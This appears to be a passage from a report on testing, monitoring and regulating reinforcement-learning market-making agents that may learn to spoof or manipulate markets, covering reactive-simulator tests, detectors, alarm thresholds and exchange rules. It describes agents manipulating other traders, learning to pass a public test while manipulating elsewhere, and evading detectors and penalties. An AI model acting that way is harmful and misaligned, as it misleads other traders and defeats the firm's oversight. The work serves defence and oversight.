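In the earlier calculation with corrected timing, this difference was about 0.005 half-spreads per step for Amazon. Over the 46,800 half-second steps of a trading day, that is about $1.50 for one-share orders. If 50-share orders filled equally often, it would be $73. That is very little for one stock, but an agent quoting 500 similar stocks with orders of that size could gain about $36,500 a day.

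The tester should repeat the calculation with wider spreads. García Arenas proves that manipulation stops paying in his model as the spread approaches zero, and finds that it pays over a wider range of inventory aversion as the spread grows. Only the ratio of inventory aversion to the spread affects the best strategy, so doubling the spread has the same effect as halving the aversion. An agent that passes the test after training in a calm month could therefore fail it if retrained with the same settings in a turbulent month, when spreads are usually wider.

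The trained agent needs its own test even if the model shows no profit from manipulation, because the agent could still find a way to profit from it. The model covers only the best prices, and errors in its inputs can make its results wrong, as they did for the rival method of Tsaknaki and colleagues. The search for the best strategy can also stop at an inferior answer, even with the true parameters, so the researchers started it from 500 random points.

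### Running the agent with sighted and blind traders

For this test, the tester freezes the agent's policy and runs it in a simulator where other traders react to its orders. The tester then repeats the run with traders who can still trade with the agent's orders but ignore them when judging supply and demand.

Running a frozen agent in the blind market, where other traders cannot react to its quotes, shows how much of its profit came from their reactions. The agent will still post large orders there because its policy has not changed. To find out why it posts them, the tester also has to train a new copy in the blind market. If the copy does not post large bids while long or large asks while short, the original agent was posting them to influence other traders.

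The figures below are invented. They are averages over 100 simulated days.

| Per day | Original agent, sighted traders | Original agent, blind traders | Copy trained and tested with blind traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large opposite-side orders | 400 | 390 | 12 |
| Large orders that would reduce inventory | 150 | 155 | 160 |
| Profit | $5,000 | $3,100 | $3,800 |

The copy posts 97% fewer large opposite-side orders than the original but about as many large orders that would reduce its inventory, so it has given up only one use of large orders. The original agent earns $1,900 a day less when nobody reacts to its orders. The copy recovers $700 of that by avoiding the risk of orders that have become useless. The remaining $1,200 is what the original gained by influencing other traders.

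Both runs should use the same random numbers, so that each simulated day has the same news and traders in both. Suppose daily profit has a standard deviation of $9,000, but the difference in profit between matching days has a standard deviation of only $2,000. After 100 days, the standard error of the $1,900 loss is $200. If the runs used independent random numbers, it would be about $1,270, and the loss could easily be due to chance. Training is random too, so the tester should train several copies in each market.

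The blind market should usually hide only the agent's volume. If it also hid the agent's prices, an honest agent that offered the best price would lose customers, and the test would count that as lost influence. But an order can also mislead through its price, as in the Canadian study, so a second run should hide both volume and price.

Even then, the blind and sighted markets differ in more than the agent's influence. Prices and inventories take different paths, and an honest agent may respond with different orders. To check whether a large order had any influence, the tester can go back to the moment before it in the sighted run, replace it with an order for one lot, and restart the simulation. If the agent's next order on the other side fills just as often, the large order had no useful influence.

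A tester should also check that the simulator can reveal manipulation. Before training any agent, *Learning Not to Spoof* simulated 1,160 market days with a hand-written spoofer, including 200 in which it traded honestly, to confirm that spoofing was profitable in the simulated market. If a known spoofer earns no more among traders who can see the order book than among traders who can't, the simulator can't reveal manipulation by the new agent either.

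Byrd's simulated market also shows how a simulator can favour a spoofer. The experimental agent's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while those of the fast traders it misled took between 21 and 399 microseconds. A tester should give the agent the speed it will have in use, because an agent that is always first can cancel its misleading orders too easily.

### Telling manipulation from inventory management

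A market maker managing its inventory honestly also posts large orders, cancels them and trades on both sides, so each sign of manipulation has an innocent explanation. The table describes an agent with a long position.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|
| **Size:** its bids are larger than its asks | It expects the price to rise, or has to quote a minimum size | Compare its bids at moments with the same forecast but different inventory |
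| **Cancellation:** it withdraws a large bid just after its ask fills | It is revising both quotes after a trade | See whether a similar bid soon replaces the old one |
| **Timing:** a large bid appears just before an offer to sell | Both orders respond to the same news, or the agent acts on a fixed clock | See how often an offer follows a small bid in a similar book |
| **Profit:** it earns less when other traders are blind to its orders | Good honest quotes attract business too | Hide only the volume of its bids |
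| **Value estimates:** it values a large bid above a small one | More of a large order can trade | Estimate both values again in the blind market |

Suppose an agent that is long five lots bids for ten more and offers one. A buyer takes the offer, and the agent cancels its bid 50 milliseconds later. After the sale, an honest agent would have slightly more room to buy. The buyer's arrival also suggests that the price may rise, so an honest agent would usually replace its bid with one at the same price or higher. If the large bid returns only when the agent has another lot on offer, an innocent explanation becomes much less likely.

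The tester should also look for cancellations just before the opposite trade, since that is when the agent in García Arenas's model withdraws its large order. Averages can hide both patterns. An agent that is long might spend most of the day offering more than it bids and still post a large bid just before its most profitable sales.

An agent's value estimates for rare situations may be badly wrong. The tester can check them by starting the simulator many times from the same state, with a large bid in half the runs and a small one in the other half, and comparing the average rewards. To distinguish spoofing from round-trip manipulation, the tester can make the large bid execute in some runs and expire in others.

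The strongest of these signs is that the agent's profit depends on its influence on other traders, because this comes closest to what manipulation means. The other signs are mostly useful for deciding where to look. One agent's records may contain only part of the evidence. García Arenas points out that a manipulative sequence can span several exchanges, and that market makers can benefit from each other's manipulative orders. The tester should therefore run all the firm's agents together and put their orders from every exchange on a single timeline.

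### Byrd's detector and its false alarms

A firm can't rerun the real market with blind traders, so once the agent is live, the firm has to look for suspicious patterns in the order records. Byrd's detector, which he later used to guide his agents, looks for such patterns. He recorded every order and cancellation in his simulated market and divided each trader's day into sequences of twenty actions. Of the 2,611,707 sequences, 84,666 (3.2%) came from the hand-written spoofer.

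The order of actions matters because, in one of Byrd's examples, the same eight purchases, bids, sales and cancellations amount to spoofing in one order but not in another.

Byrd compared six kinds of neural network and chose a convolutional one, which looks for patterns across neighbouring actions. On test data, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one spoofing sequence. Another network did slightly better, raising 32 false alarms and missing no sequences.

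Byrd left order size and price out of the detector because they did not improve its accuracy. In a comparison with one of the networks, order size alone identified only 8% of the spoofing sequences, and price alone was useless. These results may not carry over to a real market, because none of the simulated traders Byrd describes continually revises quotes on both sides, as a real market maker does. An honest market maker might therefore set off many more alarms.

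The test was also fairly easy. All the spoofing examples came from variants of one strategy, and Byrd shuffled the sequences before dividing them into training and test data, so sequences from the same simulated day could appear in both. The low error counts show that the network recognises more of the same behaviour, but they are much weaker evidence that it would recognise a strategy an agent invents.

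Even if the error rates held in a real market, many alarms would be false, because manipulation would be much rarer than in Byrd's data. His test data contained about 505,400 innocent sequences, so 36 false alarms means roughly one in 14,000. If $\pi$ is the share of sequences that are manipulative, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are true is

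$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

With Byrd's error rates, ten million sequences would give these results:

| Share of sequences that are manipulative | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2%, as in Byrd's data | 324,000 | 690 | 99.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 710 | 58% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 710 | 12% |

A firm that monitors one agent could tolerate this false-alarm rate. An agent that posts and cancels two orders every half-second produces 9,360 sequences a day and would set off about two false alarms every three days. If real market makers set off false alarms 100 times as often as Byrd's simulated traders, there would be 67 a day. If one sequence in 10,000 were manipulative, only about 1.4% of those alarms would be correct.

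Repeated alarms are better evidence of manipulation than a single alarm. An agent that has learned to manipulate will probably do so many times a day, while a coincidence that sets off the detector seldom recurs. However, a legitimate habit that resembles spoofing will set off the detector every time, so someone still has to look at what the agent did. Traders who adapt can evade detectors, so the absence of alarms doesn't prove that an agent isn't manipulating the market.

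### How far one order moves the predicted price

Fabre and Challet measure an order's size and its distance from the best price, which Byrd's detector does not use. They used records of every limit order to trade bitcoin or ether for dollars on the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase in the first week of December 2022. Their neural network predicts how the mid-price will move over the next second.

Its main inputs are running totals of recent orders. A limit order of size $v$, posted $t$ seconds ago at distance $\delta$, counts as

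$$v\,e^{-\beta t}\,e^{-\eta\delta},$$

so its weight fades with time and distance. Distance is in basis points, or hundredths of a percent of the price. With $\beta=10$ and $\eta=1$, a $50,000 bid posted a tenth of a second ago counts as about $6,800 if it is one basis point away and only $124 if it is five away. Fabre and Challet use three values of $\beta$ and four of $\eta$, and the network learns how much each total matters.

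They then added imaginary orders to the inputs and recorded the change in the predicted price move, divided by its predicted variability. Large bids raised the prediction and large asks lowered it. The effect was greatest for orders of at least $50,000 within a few basis points of the best price, though some large asks in bitcoin still had a clear effect ten basis points away. But Byrd found that distance made no difference over the range he tested, so a tester using his simulator for a market like Coinbase would need to make its traders less responsive to distant orders.

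As with the Nasdaq figures, these predictions may overstate the effect of an extra order not prompted by news. Fabre and Challet also averaged the predictions for each combination of size and distance over only ten random moments.

Their detection rule uses the network to calculate whether a new large order would have helped a spoofer. For a bid, it compares the expected cost of selling $100 of the asset with and without that bid in the book. The calculation includes the risk that the large bid fills and the spoofer has to resell the asset at a loss. The rule flags the bid if it lowers the expected cost.

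Fabre and Challet applied the rule to 88.3 million orders from four days in December 2024, two years after the network's training data. The rule flagged 31% of the 8.6 million large orders, those of at least $4,500. This percentage is not an estimate of how many were spoofing, because the data did not identify traders and nobody could check whether the person who posted a flagged bid had anything to sell. The rule also produced about 2.7 million flags, or nearly eight a second, far too many for people to review.

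Fabre and Challet report that flagged orders were larger than others, lay further from the best price, and preceded bigger price moves. They take this as evidence that the method works. But the rule selects orders that should move the price and are unlikely to fill, so it would pick out large, distant orders whether or not anyone was spoofing. For the same reason, the near absence of flagged orders at the best price is weak evidence that spoofers avoid that price.

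The rule is more useful to a firm checking its own agent, because the firm knows what the agent held. It can ignore a flagged bid if the agent had nothing to sell, and count how often the agent posts such bids when it is long. The firm would still have to allow for honest reasons for these bids, such as Fabre and Challet's observation that market makers may quote at many price levels to protect themselves against a sudden large move.

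The firm would need to train the network on its own market and retrain it regularly. Speed should not be an obstacle, since the rule took less than 100 microseconds per order. Fabre and Challet also found that large bitcoin orders affected the predicted price of ether, and found weaker evidence that large ether orders affected the predicted price of bitcoin. The firm should therefore monitor related products together.

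### Watching the agent after release

A retrained agent should be tested as a new agent, even if its code and reward are the same. Before it goes live, the firm can give the old and new policies the same few thousand stored order books and inventories and compare the orders they choose. If the new policy posts large bids in 3% of the situations where it is long and the old one did so in 0.1%, the firm should find out why. The new policy should then go through the blind comparison again, and the firm should keep the old one so that it can switch back.

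Even a frozen policy can start to behave differently when it meets situations that were rare in training. The firm should regularly re-estimate the spread, fill probabilities and regime changes, in case other traders have adapted to the agent.

García Arenas suggests watching the market as a whole for a more volatile microprice. The microprice is an average of the best bid and ask that moves towards the ask when the bid queue is longer. In the order book from the first section it is 100.36, and a 200-unit bid at the best price would raise it to 100.47 without any trade. Quote-based manipulation therefore makes the microprice more volatile, but García Arenas says it is unclear how anyone would know how volatile it would have been without the manipulation.

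A firm can create a partial baseline for its own agent by halving the agent's maximum order size in randomly chosen ten-minute periods and comparing those periods with the rest. If the agent's small orders fill less often under the limit, its large orders on the opposite side of the book were probably attracting other traders. The experiment only removes large orders from the market, so it doesn't mislead anyone.

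Testing and monitoring require records of orders and cancellations as well as completed trades. Byrd cites a 2016 experiment by Leangarun and colleagues in which a neural network with only trade data detected pump-and-dump schemes but not spoofing. Byrd recorded the sender, time, side, distance from the best price and quantity of each order or cancellation.

A firm needs more than Byrd's fields to explain why its agent acted. It should also store the order book as the agent saw it, the agent's inventory and forecasts, the version of the policy, any random numbers used to choose the action, and the estimated values of the alternative actions. To check that the records are complete, the firm can feed a day of stored inputs back into the stored policy and see whether it produces the same orders.

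The firm should decide before release what will trigger a human review and what will stop the agent. The thresholds below are illustrative and suit an agent that triggers two false alarms every three days.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Three detector alarms in one day | A person reviews the sequences before trading resumes the next day |
| Ten detector alarms in one day | The system stops the agent automatically |
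| An order that breaks the agent's size or direction limits | The system blocks the order and stops the agent |
| Orders that do not match the stored policy, or a gap in the records | The system stops the agent until someone finds the cause |

If false alarms are independent, chance alone will produce three or more on about one day in 33, which is often enough to keep reviewers in practice, but almost never ten in a day. A firm whose detector raises more false alarms than this has to set higher thresholds or improve the detector, because reviewers who dismiss dozens of alarms a day will eventually dismiss a real one.

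### After an alarm

Once the agent stops, the system should cancel its open orders and hand any remaining position to a person or a simple program that trades in small orders. The firm should then save the policy, the code, the records and the market data before anyone retrains or repairs anything. Its compliance staff and lawyers should take part from the start, because the firm now knows about a possible problem.

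The reviewer first puts the large order, the opposite order and the cancellation on one timeline, together with the agent's inventory and forecast at each moment. The reviewer can then recreate the situation in the simulator, replace the large order with a small one and see whether the opposite order still fills as quickly. If the innocent explanation is that the agent forecast rising prices, the stored forecast should show it.

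If the pattern looks manipulative, the firm should search earlier days for the same sequence, check every other agent that shares the policy or the training set-up, and estimate how much the strategy earned and which trades it affected. The firm's lawyers will need these findings to decide what to report and to whom.

A repaired agent should repeat the full set of tests before it returns to the market. Penalizing the agent in its reward for triggering the alarm would have the same weakness as the detector penalties described earlier. A better repair removes the gain from manipulation, for example by tightening the limit on order size, and the blind comparison can show whether it worked.

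If the alarm was false, the reviewer should record the innocent explanation and the evidence for it. If the same explanation keeps recurring, someone other than the original reviewer should check whether it is still true.

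## What supervisors and exchanges can change

A firm pays the whole cost of testing its agent against traders that react to it and monitoring the agent afterward, but much of the benefit goes to other traders. Some firms will therefore do too little unless a supervisor requires more or an exchange makes misleading orders less profitable.

### Duties that already apply

In the EU, the technical standard RTS 6 requires a firm to test a trading algorithm before using it and again after a substantial update. The tests should ensure, among other things, that the algorithm doesn't behave in an unintended way. A companion standard, RTS 7, requires exchanges to give their members somewhere to test, which can be a realistic simulation or a set of dummy instruments. Neither standard requires simulated traders to respond to displayed orders, so a firm could test its agent on replayed data and see large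 bids that seem to have no effect.

The rules deal better with retraining. In a supervisory briefing, ESMA (2026), the EU's securities markets regulator, defines a material change as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. It lists retraining a machine-learning component among the changes after which a firm should consider retesting. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that retrains its agent every night therefore can't easily argue that each change was too small to count. But the briefing is not binding, and national supervisors can ignore it without explaining why.

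An agent can also start to manipulate without being modified. Suppose a firm freezes a policy that posts large bids for a harmless reason, and six months later other traders begin to follow volume imbalance. The bids now mislead those traders, but the algorithm hasn't changed, so nothing triggers a new test. The firm might not review it until the annual self-assessment that RTS 6 requires. The firm's risk managers carry out that assessment and its senior managers approve it. ESMA wants supervisors to check how firms take account of AI in it.

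Several other European duties would rarely stop a misleading quote. The stress test checks that a firm's systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months, and a manipulative agent could easily pass it. Limits on the price, size and number of orders also apply to market makers' quotes, but they are meant to stop errors, such as a trader typing too many zeros. They would let through a bid for 609 Amazon shares, which was enough to make an average book buy-heavy but worth only about $60,000 in April 2023.

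A firm can make these limits more useful because it sets their values. It could cap each order at a share of the volume that other traders display, as in the design described earlier. ESMA says that traders should not be able to override such a limit or get around it by splitting an order. It recommends building the limit into the algorithm's code where possible.

According to ESMA, a trading firm that buys its agent from a supplier remains fully responsible for these duties and must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. It must also be able to explain how AI affects the algorithm's decisions, which is difficult when the algorithm is a neural network trained on a full order book. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not classify AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk, although the list of high-risk uses comes up for review every year.

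In the United States, the SEC's market-access rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed credit limits, look like mistakes, or break any rule that can be checked before the order enters the market. That excludes most quote-based manipulation, because whether a large bid is manipulative depends on what the trader does next. FINRA requires people who design, develop or significantly modify an algorithmic trading strategy, and those who supervise that work day to day, to register and pass an exam on trading rules. The exam might help a developer recognise spoofing in a chart, but it can't show whether an agent will learn to spoof. It is also unclear who has modified the strategy if a scheduled program retrains the agent overnight.

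In 2015, the CFTC proposed testing and registration rules for algorithmic traders in US futures. It withdrew them in 2020 and instead adopted broad principles that make exchanges responsible for rules that prevent market disruption.

The United Kingdom kept RTS 6 as domestic law when it left the EU, so UK firms have the same testing duty without ESMA's later advice on retraining. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, also supervises banks and the largest investment firms. It expects them to keep an inventory of their algorithms and to approve each one before use.

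| Duty | Manipulation that works only when other traders react | Manipulation that appears only after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK testing by the firm | Caught only if the firm chooses a reactive simulator | Caught if the firm treats retraining as a material change and tests for manipulation |
| EU testing facilities at exchanges | Caught only if the exchange's simulated traders react | Depends on whether the firm uses the facility again |
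| Order limits (EU, UK and US) | Missed, unless the limit depends on the size of the book | Same limits apply to the new policy |
| Automated surveillance by the firm (EU and UK) | Caught in live trading if the system recognises the pattern | Same |
| FINRA registration | Missed, because the exam tests the person | Missed, though someone may be accountable for the change |

### What authorities have said about learned manipulation

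In 2021, before most of these experiments, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, warned that AI could make illegal practices such as spoofing harder for supervisors to identify. García Arenas cites the OECD and the AFM as authorities worried that algorithms would learn to manipulate markets, although no firm in the AFM's survey was using reinforcement learning at the time.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. It added that models could manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it. The FCA reviewed algorithmic trading controls at a group of trading firms in 2025, assessing them against the British version of RTS 6.

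International and American bodies have been less specific. In a March 2025 report, IOSCO listed the risks of AI in capital markets and left possible recommendations for later work. The CFTC's staff reminded firms of their existing duties in a December 2024 advisory. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive models. That proposal concerned how firms treat their clients, so it would have had little effect on a market maker trading for itself.

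ESMA's 2026 briefing is the most useful of these documents for supervising an agent, because it names retraining as an event to check. ESMA says it may update the briefing as technology develops, and an obvious addition would be a sentence asking firms to test the agent in a market that reacts to its quotes.

### Narrower spreads

An exchange can also try to make manipulation less profitable. In García Arenas's model, manipulation stops paying as the quoted spread approaches zero, for two reasons. A small spread makes market orders cheap, so an agent that wants to sell can do so at once instead of tilting the book to attract a buyer. The profit from a round trip also shrinks with the spread, while the penalty for holding inventory stays the same.

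But a useful reduction would have to be very large. In the earlier Amazon calculation, large orders stopped being worthwhile for an agent with no inventory once its inventory aversion exceeded about 0.09 times the spread. An agent with an aversion of $0.0001 would therefore keep posting them until the spread fell below about 0.11 cents, compared with Amazon's average of 1.2 cents. Honest quoting with small orders would stop slightly before the manipulation did, at about 0.115 cents.

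This result also depends on the agent's inventory aversion staying fixed. A firm whose agent stops quoting when spreads narrow would probably retrain it with a lower aversion, and halving both the aversion and the spread brings the manipulation back.

An exchange or regulator can narrow spreads by allowing smaller price steps, or ticks. In 2024 the SEC adopted half-cent ticks for shares with an average quoted spread of 1.5 cents or less, though it later postponed the change. Smaller ticks divide the same volume among more prices, which shortens the queue at the best bid and lets smaller orders tilt it. García Arenas's result does not include this effect, because he narrows the spread without changing how the book behaves. Market makers also earn less on every trade when spreads narrow, and smaller ticks let a competitor get ahead of them by offering a slightly better price.

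### Deeper order books

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets*, tested a broader version of the same idea. They simulated a market with 12 traders who ignore the order book, 12 who learn from it, one market maker and one spoofer. The market maker posts a ladder of small orders on each side. To make the market less liquid, the researchers widened the gap between the two ladders or the spacing between orders within each ladder.

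Every time the spoofer arrives, it posts a bid for 200 units one tick below the best bid and offers one unit for sale. It can choose only the price of that unit. One version always asks one tick more than the asset's estimated value. Another uses the price that earned the most among 20 alternatives, and a third was trained to set the price by reinforcement learning. The trained version could not leave out the misleading 200-unit bid, so the study doesn't show an agent discovering spoofing.

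All three versions made money in all nine markets. The two that set prices more carefully earned much more in the illiquid markets, where they moved the mid-price further and harmed traders who learn from the book more. Traders who ignore the book gained because the misled traders paid them higher prices. Bystanders gained similarly in Byrd's simulation.

Each cell below gives the most profitable asking price, in ticks above the asset's estimated value, for a spoofer that arrives about every 50 steps. The percentage shows how much more this spoofer earned than one that arrives about every 167 steps. Gu and colleagues averaged their results over 40,000 simulations for each setting.

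| Gap between the ladders | Rungs 10 ticks apart | Rungs 50 ticks apart | Rungs 100 ticks apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ticks | 10; 34.5% | 40; 26.5% | 100; 20.6% |
| 64 ticks | 40; 32.7% | 80; 21.1% | 110; 16.4% |
| 256 ticks | 100; 14.2% | 110; 18.7% | 140; 12.6% |

In the most liquid market, the spoofer asks for only 10 ticks and relies on selling often. In the least liquid one, it can ask for 140, sell less often and still earn more. Gu and colleagues suggest that spoofers switch between these approaches at some critical level of liquidity. Nine settings are too few to locate that level, and a supervisor could not infer a threshold for a real exchange from them.

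In this simulation, depth from the market maker counters spoofing in two ways. Traders who learn from the order book treat an unfilled order as evidence that its price was too low to buy or too high to sell. An unfilled bid for 200 units therefore leads them to bid more, but the market maker's sell orders near the true value pull their estimates back down. Those orders also compete with the spoofer, because any buyer who raises a bid trades first with the market maker's cheaper offers.

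Martínez-Miranda and co-authors had concluded the opposite, that liquidity helps a spoofer by letting it trade faster. The two results are compatible because a manipulator benefits from having many buyers in the market but not many other sellers.

Gu and colleagues' simulated market maker centres its ladder on an estimate of the asset's value that comes from outside the order book, so the spoofer can't mislead it. Real market makers lack this protection. They use the book's imbalance as an input, so they would raise their own quotes after a large misleading bid and strengthen the false signal. The simulation therefore probably overstates how well depth protects a market.

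Exchanges usually obtain depth by giving fee rebates to firms that promise to quote a minimum size within a maximum spread. An honest market maker that accepts has to keep quoting when prices are volatile and informed traders pose the greatest risk to it. Gu and colleagues do not report what their market maker earned, so their study can't be used to estimate how large the rebates would have to be. These schemes carry another risk if a market maker's agent has learned to manipulate, because the firm can explain the agent's large orders as part of its obligation to display them.

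### Which order books need attention

An exchange can vary its measures by stock. García Arenas suggests that regulators monitor fill probabilities in different order books to find those where manipulation is most likely. For example, starting the manipulative sequence in a sell-heavy book is more attractive when a buy order there is likely to be filled.

In his figures, the top-ranked stock depends on the measure. At half-second steps, a buy order in a sell-heavy book is most likely to fill in Tesla, at 18.2%. The rise in fill probability from a neutral book is largest in Apple, at 4.2 percentage points, but the largest proportional rise is in Cisco, from 0.64% to 2.01%. A manipulator earns money from additional fills, so the rise in percentage points is the best of the three measures for ranking stocks. The supervisor should multiply it by the spread, since a fill is worth more in a stock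 with a wide spread.

### Slower cancellations

Exchanges could impose a minimum resting time on every member's orders, which would deter spoofers more than round-trip manipulators. The effect would also depend on the length of the minimum. A quarter of a second would not restrict the agent in García Arenas's model, because its orders already last half a second.

Comparing fast and slow spoofers gives some idea of the benefit. A spoofer that could revise its orders less than a third as often earned about 26% less in the most liquid market and 11% less in the least liquid one, so slowing it helped least where spoofing did the most harm. Gu and colleagues slowed only the spoofer, but a resting time would also slow the market maker whose fresh quotes compete with the spoofer. Honest market makers would also bear the cost of outdated quotes described earlier.

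### Fees for cancelled orders

EU law lets exchanges charge more for an order that a member cancels than for one that trades, and vary the fee with how long the order was in the book. In García Arenas's model, a cancellation fee discourages manipulation only if it rises with the number of shares cancelled. A flat fee per order would not work, because a large order and a small one would cost the same.

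The earlier Amazon figures give a rough size for a cancellation fee. With lots of 50 shares, a charge of about $0.0066 per large order removed the gain from manipulation. A manipulative bid for 609 shares contains 559 more than an honest bid for one lot, so a fee of about 1.2 cents per 1,000 cancelled shares would have the same effect. Under this fee, an honest agent that posts one lot every half-second would pay about 2.4% of its income from the spread.

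Other honest market makers would pay far more than this. One that revised its quote ten times in each half-second would give up about a quarter of that income, as would one that displayed 500 shares at a time but still sold only 50 when an order filled. The fee is therefore hardest on firms that keep their quotes up to date or offer depth. The calculation also leaves out any gain from moving the price, and the fee would have to be higher to offset that gain.

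An exchange should charge for expired orders as well as cancelled ones, because agents would otherwise switch to orders that expire automatically. García Arenas argues that such orders also fall outside the American definition of spoofing.

### Batch auctions and hidden orders

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together at a single price. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed this in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) to end the contest to be fastest, but it could also help against spoofing. If the exchange keeps orders secret until the auction, nobody can react to a misleading bid beforehand.

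In periodic auctions, a manipulator can show a large bid at no risk if the exchange displays unfilled orders after each auction and lets their owners cancel before the next one. If displayed orders have to take part in the next auction, the bid might fill. Manipulators can also distort the provisional price if the exchange publishes one while it collects orders.

Batch auctions burden honest market makers less than a resting time does. When news arrives, a market maker can withdraw an old quote before the auction, and a faster trader can't trade against it first. The main drawbacks are that market makers must wait for the next auction to hedge a position and can't offer customers an immediate trade. There is little evidence on how batch auctions affect spoofing, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning about how they work.

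In *A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Wellman (2018) studied an exchange that hides a set number of price levels on each side of the order book, starting from the best price. For other traders to see a spoofer's large order, the spoofer has to place it further from the best bid, where it reveals less about the current price. The researchers simulated the same two kinds of trader, those who learn from the book and those who ignore it, and let them change strategy in response.

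Cloaking helped in only some markets, because it also hides genuine information from traders who learn from the order book. In tests, spoofers that sent small orders to discover what was hidden gained too little to justify the effort and risk.

Honest market makers would find it harder to judge their place in the queue and the competition they face. Hiding the best prices would also conflict with transparency rules in many stock markets, where investors use those prices to check whether they got a fair deal. Hiding only the volumes would remove the imbalance signal, but traders could no longer see buying or selling pressure building between two permitted prices. Korea's experience in 2002 supports a more targeted approach, hiding only the figure that spoofers exploit.

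### What a fine has to achieve

Cartea and colleagues model how a sanction affects a trader who takes it into account. An investor has 300 seconds to sell 30 shares of Intel and pays an expected fine for every second of spoofing. The researchers simulated the sale 10,000 times at each level of the fine. The table gives averages. Extra revenue is what the investor earns beyond an honest seller, before subtracting the fine.

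| Expected fine per second | Shares sold with limit orders | Shares sold with market orders | Shares bought by misleading orders | Extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 | $12.13 |
| $0.027 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 4.5 | $7.07 |
| $0.04 | 5.9 | 24.1 | 0 | $0 |

Without a fine, the investor spoofs for most of the five minutes, and the average price ends up about 52 cents higher than it would be without spoofing. The middle fine reduces spoofing, and the highest one ends it. The highest fine would come to $12.00 for 300 seconds of spoofing, almost as much as the investor could gain. At a much lower fine, $0.0045 a second, the investor stops spoofing when it has few shares left to sell, because the gain no longer covers the risk, but it continues in the most profitable cases.

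For a sale of realistic size, such as 30 lots of 300 shares, an investor would gain about $3,600 from unpunished spoofing. If the authorities fined one such sale in 1,000, each fine would have to be about $3.6 million to offset the expected gain. Both estimates are probably too high, because Cartea and colleagues assume that other traders fully believe the false signal and that this raises the price.

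More importantly, their investor knows the expected fine and includes it in every decision. A learning agent does so only if someone puts the fine into its reward. If a regulator fines the firm two years after the trading, the firm pays, but the agent's value estimates stay the same. Deducting the fine from the reward when it arrives would not help either, because with a discount factor of 0.95 and half-second steps, a penalty one minute away has only 0.2% of its full weight.

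A firm has to either penalize the agent immediately for creating legal risk or change the design so that the agent can't profit from misleading orders. A limit on order size is more dependable than a penalty because the agent can learn to avoid the penalty.

A firm that doesn't know about the manipulation has no reason to do either. By the earlier estimate, an agent quoting 500 stocks like Amazon might gain $36,500 a day from misleading orders, or about $9 million in a trading year. Even a firm that knew this might keep the money if the fine were $15 million and it thought the chance of being fined was below 60% a year. A firm that had never measured the gain would not make that comparison. Penalties for failing to test would affect that firm sooner, because a supervisor can ask for test results before any manipulation has come to light.

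### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a firm would pay whenever its agent's orders misled other traders, however careful it had been. The main advantage is that a firm could no longer plead ignorance, so it would be better off finding the problem early. The firm can also fix the problem more cheaply than anyone else.

The difficulty is again deciding what counts as misleading without discouraging honest market makers from posting large orders. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), Yavar Bathaee also argued against strict liability for AI in general. He preferred a sliding scale on which courts would require less proof of intent when a firm gave an opaque system more autonomy. Among market makers, this would put most of the risk on firms that let a neural network choose order sizes without supervision. But the parties would have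 to argue in every case about how autonomous and opaque the system was.

Making trading firms strictly liable for manipulation would matter most in US futures markets, because European law already comes close to doing so. It would not make manipulation easier to detect.

### Mandatory simulation tests

A supervisor could require every learning agent to pass a test against simulated traders that react to it, before release and after each retraining. This would close the clearest gap in the current rules. It would also find some manipulation before anyone lost money, which fines and detectors cannot do. Exchanges are well placed to build the simulators because their order records identify each member, and EU rules already require them to provide testing facilities.

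Testing an agent in a single simulated market would not be enough. In Gu and colleagues' simulations, a 200-unit bid moved prices noticeably in the least liquid market but hardly at all in the most liquid one, so an agent could pass in one and fail in the other. Finding the best asking prices across all nine markets took about 7.2 million simulated runs. A group of academics managed this, so computing costs should not prevent a large firm from doing so. They could burden a small firm that retrains its agent every night, but that firm could run a short test daily and the full set monthly.

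If the simulator were public, firms could also train their agents to pass the test, and an agent could learn to behave well there while manipulating elsewhere. But a firm whose agent failed in a secret simulator would struggle to find out why or to challenge a mistake. A reasonable compromise is to publish the simulator and keep some of its settings private, such as how strongly traders respond to imbalance. Even then, passing would show only that the agent did not manipulate those simulated traders, so it shouldn't protect the firm from liability for what happens in the live market.

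### Required detectors

EU firms already have to run automated surveillance for signs of manipulation. A stronger rule could set a minimum standard for the detectors they use or require the exchange to run one on all its members. The exchange sees more orders than any one firm does, so it could notice market makers that benefit from each other's misleading orders.

An exchange sees only its own order book. To catch manipulation across exchanges, regulators need combined records, which the United States collects for shares and options in its Consolidated Audit Trail. An exchange also has a commercial reason to be lenient with busy market makers, who are among its best customers.

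A standard detector would give every firm the same patterns to avoid, and its false alarms would fall mostly on honest market makers, who cancel more orders than anyone else. It would also catch misleading orders only after they had reached the market. A supervisor who could add just one duty should therefore choose the simulation test and use detectors to look for what it missed. The test also produces a record that somebody at the firm has to read and sign, so the firm cannot later claim that it did not know.
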